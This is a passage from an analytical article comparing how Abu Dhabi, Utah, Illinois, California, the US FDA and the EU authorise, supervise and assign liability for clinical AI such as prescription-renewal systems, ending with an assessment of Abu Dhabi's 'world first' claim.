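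The disagreement sharpens when a physician no longer reads each case. If only people can hold a licence, some physician must put her name to thousands of renewals she has never seen. The AMA also wants to protect physicians from liability for AI errors they could not prevent. If the software cannot hold the licence and the physician should not be blamed, the developer or the hospital has to take responsibility. A regulator would then need to decide which companies may take on that responsibility, for which activities and on what evidence, and that would amount to licensing in most respects.

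DoH's framework seems to sit between the two positions. It borrows scope of practice and supervision from licensing by authorising stated activities, and it limits permission to a tested use, as device regulation does. For prescription renewals, this is probably better than either system alone. It does less to answer Bressman and colleagues, because a regulator that approves one activity at a time would still struggle with a general system that can perform hundreds of them.

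### Places that keep AI out of clinical roles

Some US states have instead restricted clinical AI. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bans offering therapy through AI or letting AI make therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administration and some supporting tasks. Violations can bring fines of up to $10,000. Good trial results do not exempt a developer from the ban, whereas in Utah or Abu Dhabi better evidence could lead to more authority for an AI system.

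There are good reasons to treat therapy more strictly than prescription refills. A person in crisis may not notice bad advice, and experts agree less often about how to respond to a distressed message than to a potassium result. But a complete ban blocks systems that might help people who cannot find or afford a therapist, and many of them will use a general chatbot anyway. Illinois could have allowed supervised trials, which would have shown whether its fears were justified.

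Other rules restrict how AI products may be presented. Since January 2026, California has barred them from using terms or designs that imply their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The law firm Quarles notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that some states have passed laws reserving licences for humans. A product named "AI Clinician" might be difficult to sell in such states, even if its tasks were lawful.

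These laws conflict less with Utah's approach than they appear to. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy, while Utah lets Legion's system renew an antidepressant that a clinician has already chosen. Both states regulate specific activities, and they could agree about each of these two even if they view AI in general very differently.

### Four approaches compared

The table compares the main routes to permission. The Abu Dhabi entries rely on summaries of the framework and on the emirate's other rules.

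| | Abu Dhabi | Utah | US federal device route | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is authorised | Stated clinical activities | One company's product for listed tasks, for up to a year at a time | A device for a stated use | A device for a stated purpose |
| On what evidence | Competence in each activity, with no public pass mark | Expert review of the proposal, then agreement with physicians in stages | Safety and effectiveness, or similarity to a device already on sale | Clinical evaluation, normally checked by an independent body |
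| Under whose supervision | Physicians, with their exact duties unclear | Physicians working with the company, plus state audits | Depends on the approved use and state law | Depends on the approved purpose and national law |
| Who answers for harm | Unsettled for AI that acts alone, with federal liability law in force | The company and the named physician, though courts have not tested this | Mostly for state courts to decide | The manufacturer for defective software, and clinicians or hospitals under national law |

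In Utah, the company must either insure itself against errors by its AI or carry malpractice insurance that covers them. Doctronic says it has such a policy. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, explains that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system bears the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally does. Utah's requirement at least means that patients can probably sue someone who is able to pay damages. The public summaries of DoH's framework do not establish this for Abu Dhabi.

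The European Union offers patients a clearer claim against the manufacturer. A new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. This would help the woman on lisinopril if the system handled swelling badly, but less so if the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

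The EU is less well prepared for AI systems to prescribe. Its device rules allow the software to be approved, and its AI Act will add requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, but each member state decides who may practise medicine. A developer with European approval could still find that no member state allowed its system to prescribe. Abu Dhabi has an advantage because DoH regulates both the clinics and the people who work in them, though it must work within UAE federal law, as Utah must work within US law.

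Utah has disclosed more about its supervision than the other three. A hospital there can read the drug list, the review phases and the results, and see which decisions the state later changed. DoH could gain a lot of credibility by publishing the same information for its first authorisation.

### How far the "world first" claim holds

The summary in Emirates 24|7 calls the framework "world-first". That is wrong if it means that no regulator had previously let AI do clinical work without a clinician deciding each case. The FDA allowed this for eye screening in 2018, and ChestLink gained approval in Europe in 2022.

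Abu Dhabi was also not the first government to create a legal route for AI prescribing. Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic a year before DoH's announcement, and Nolla received permission to start new treatments a few weeks before it. Doctronic's physicians were still approving each renewal when the early results appeared, so Utah is less far ahead in autonomous prescribing than in granting permission for it. But DoH is not publicly known to have authorised any system. Bressman and colleagues had already proposed licensing clinical AI, and Utah had put a version of the idea to its medical board.

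The claim to be first is best supported when read narrowly. DoH appears to be the first health regulator to publish one general framework for the research, authorisation and oversight of AI systems that perform clinicians' work, with competence assessed activity by activity. Device regulators have general rules, but these cover products, not who may practise. The AMA published its framework a week earlier, but a professional association cannot authorise AI systems to practise. No earlier equivalent from another health regulator is publicly known, though one could exist in a language or country that has attracted less attention.

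Utah comes closest to challenging even this version of the claim. Its review steps and scoring rubric apply to any clinical AI proposal, so its programme is more than a single contract. The main difference is that a successful company in Utah receives a temporary exemption from the rules, whereas DoH seems to be making authorisation part of its ordinary regulation. If DoH's framework turns out to permit only research, that difference would largely disappear, and Utah would have a good case for being first.
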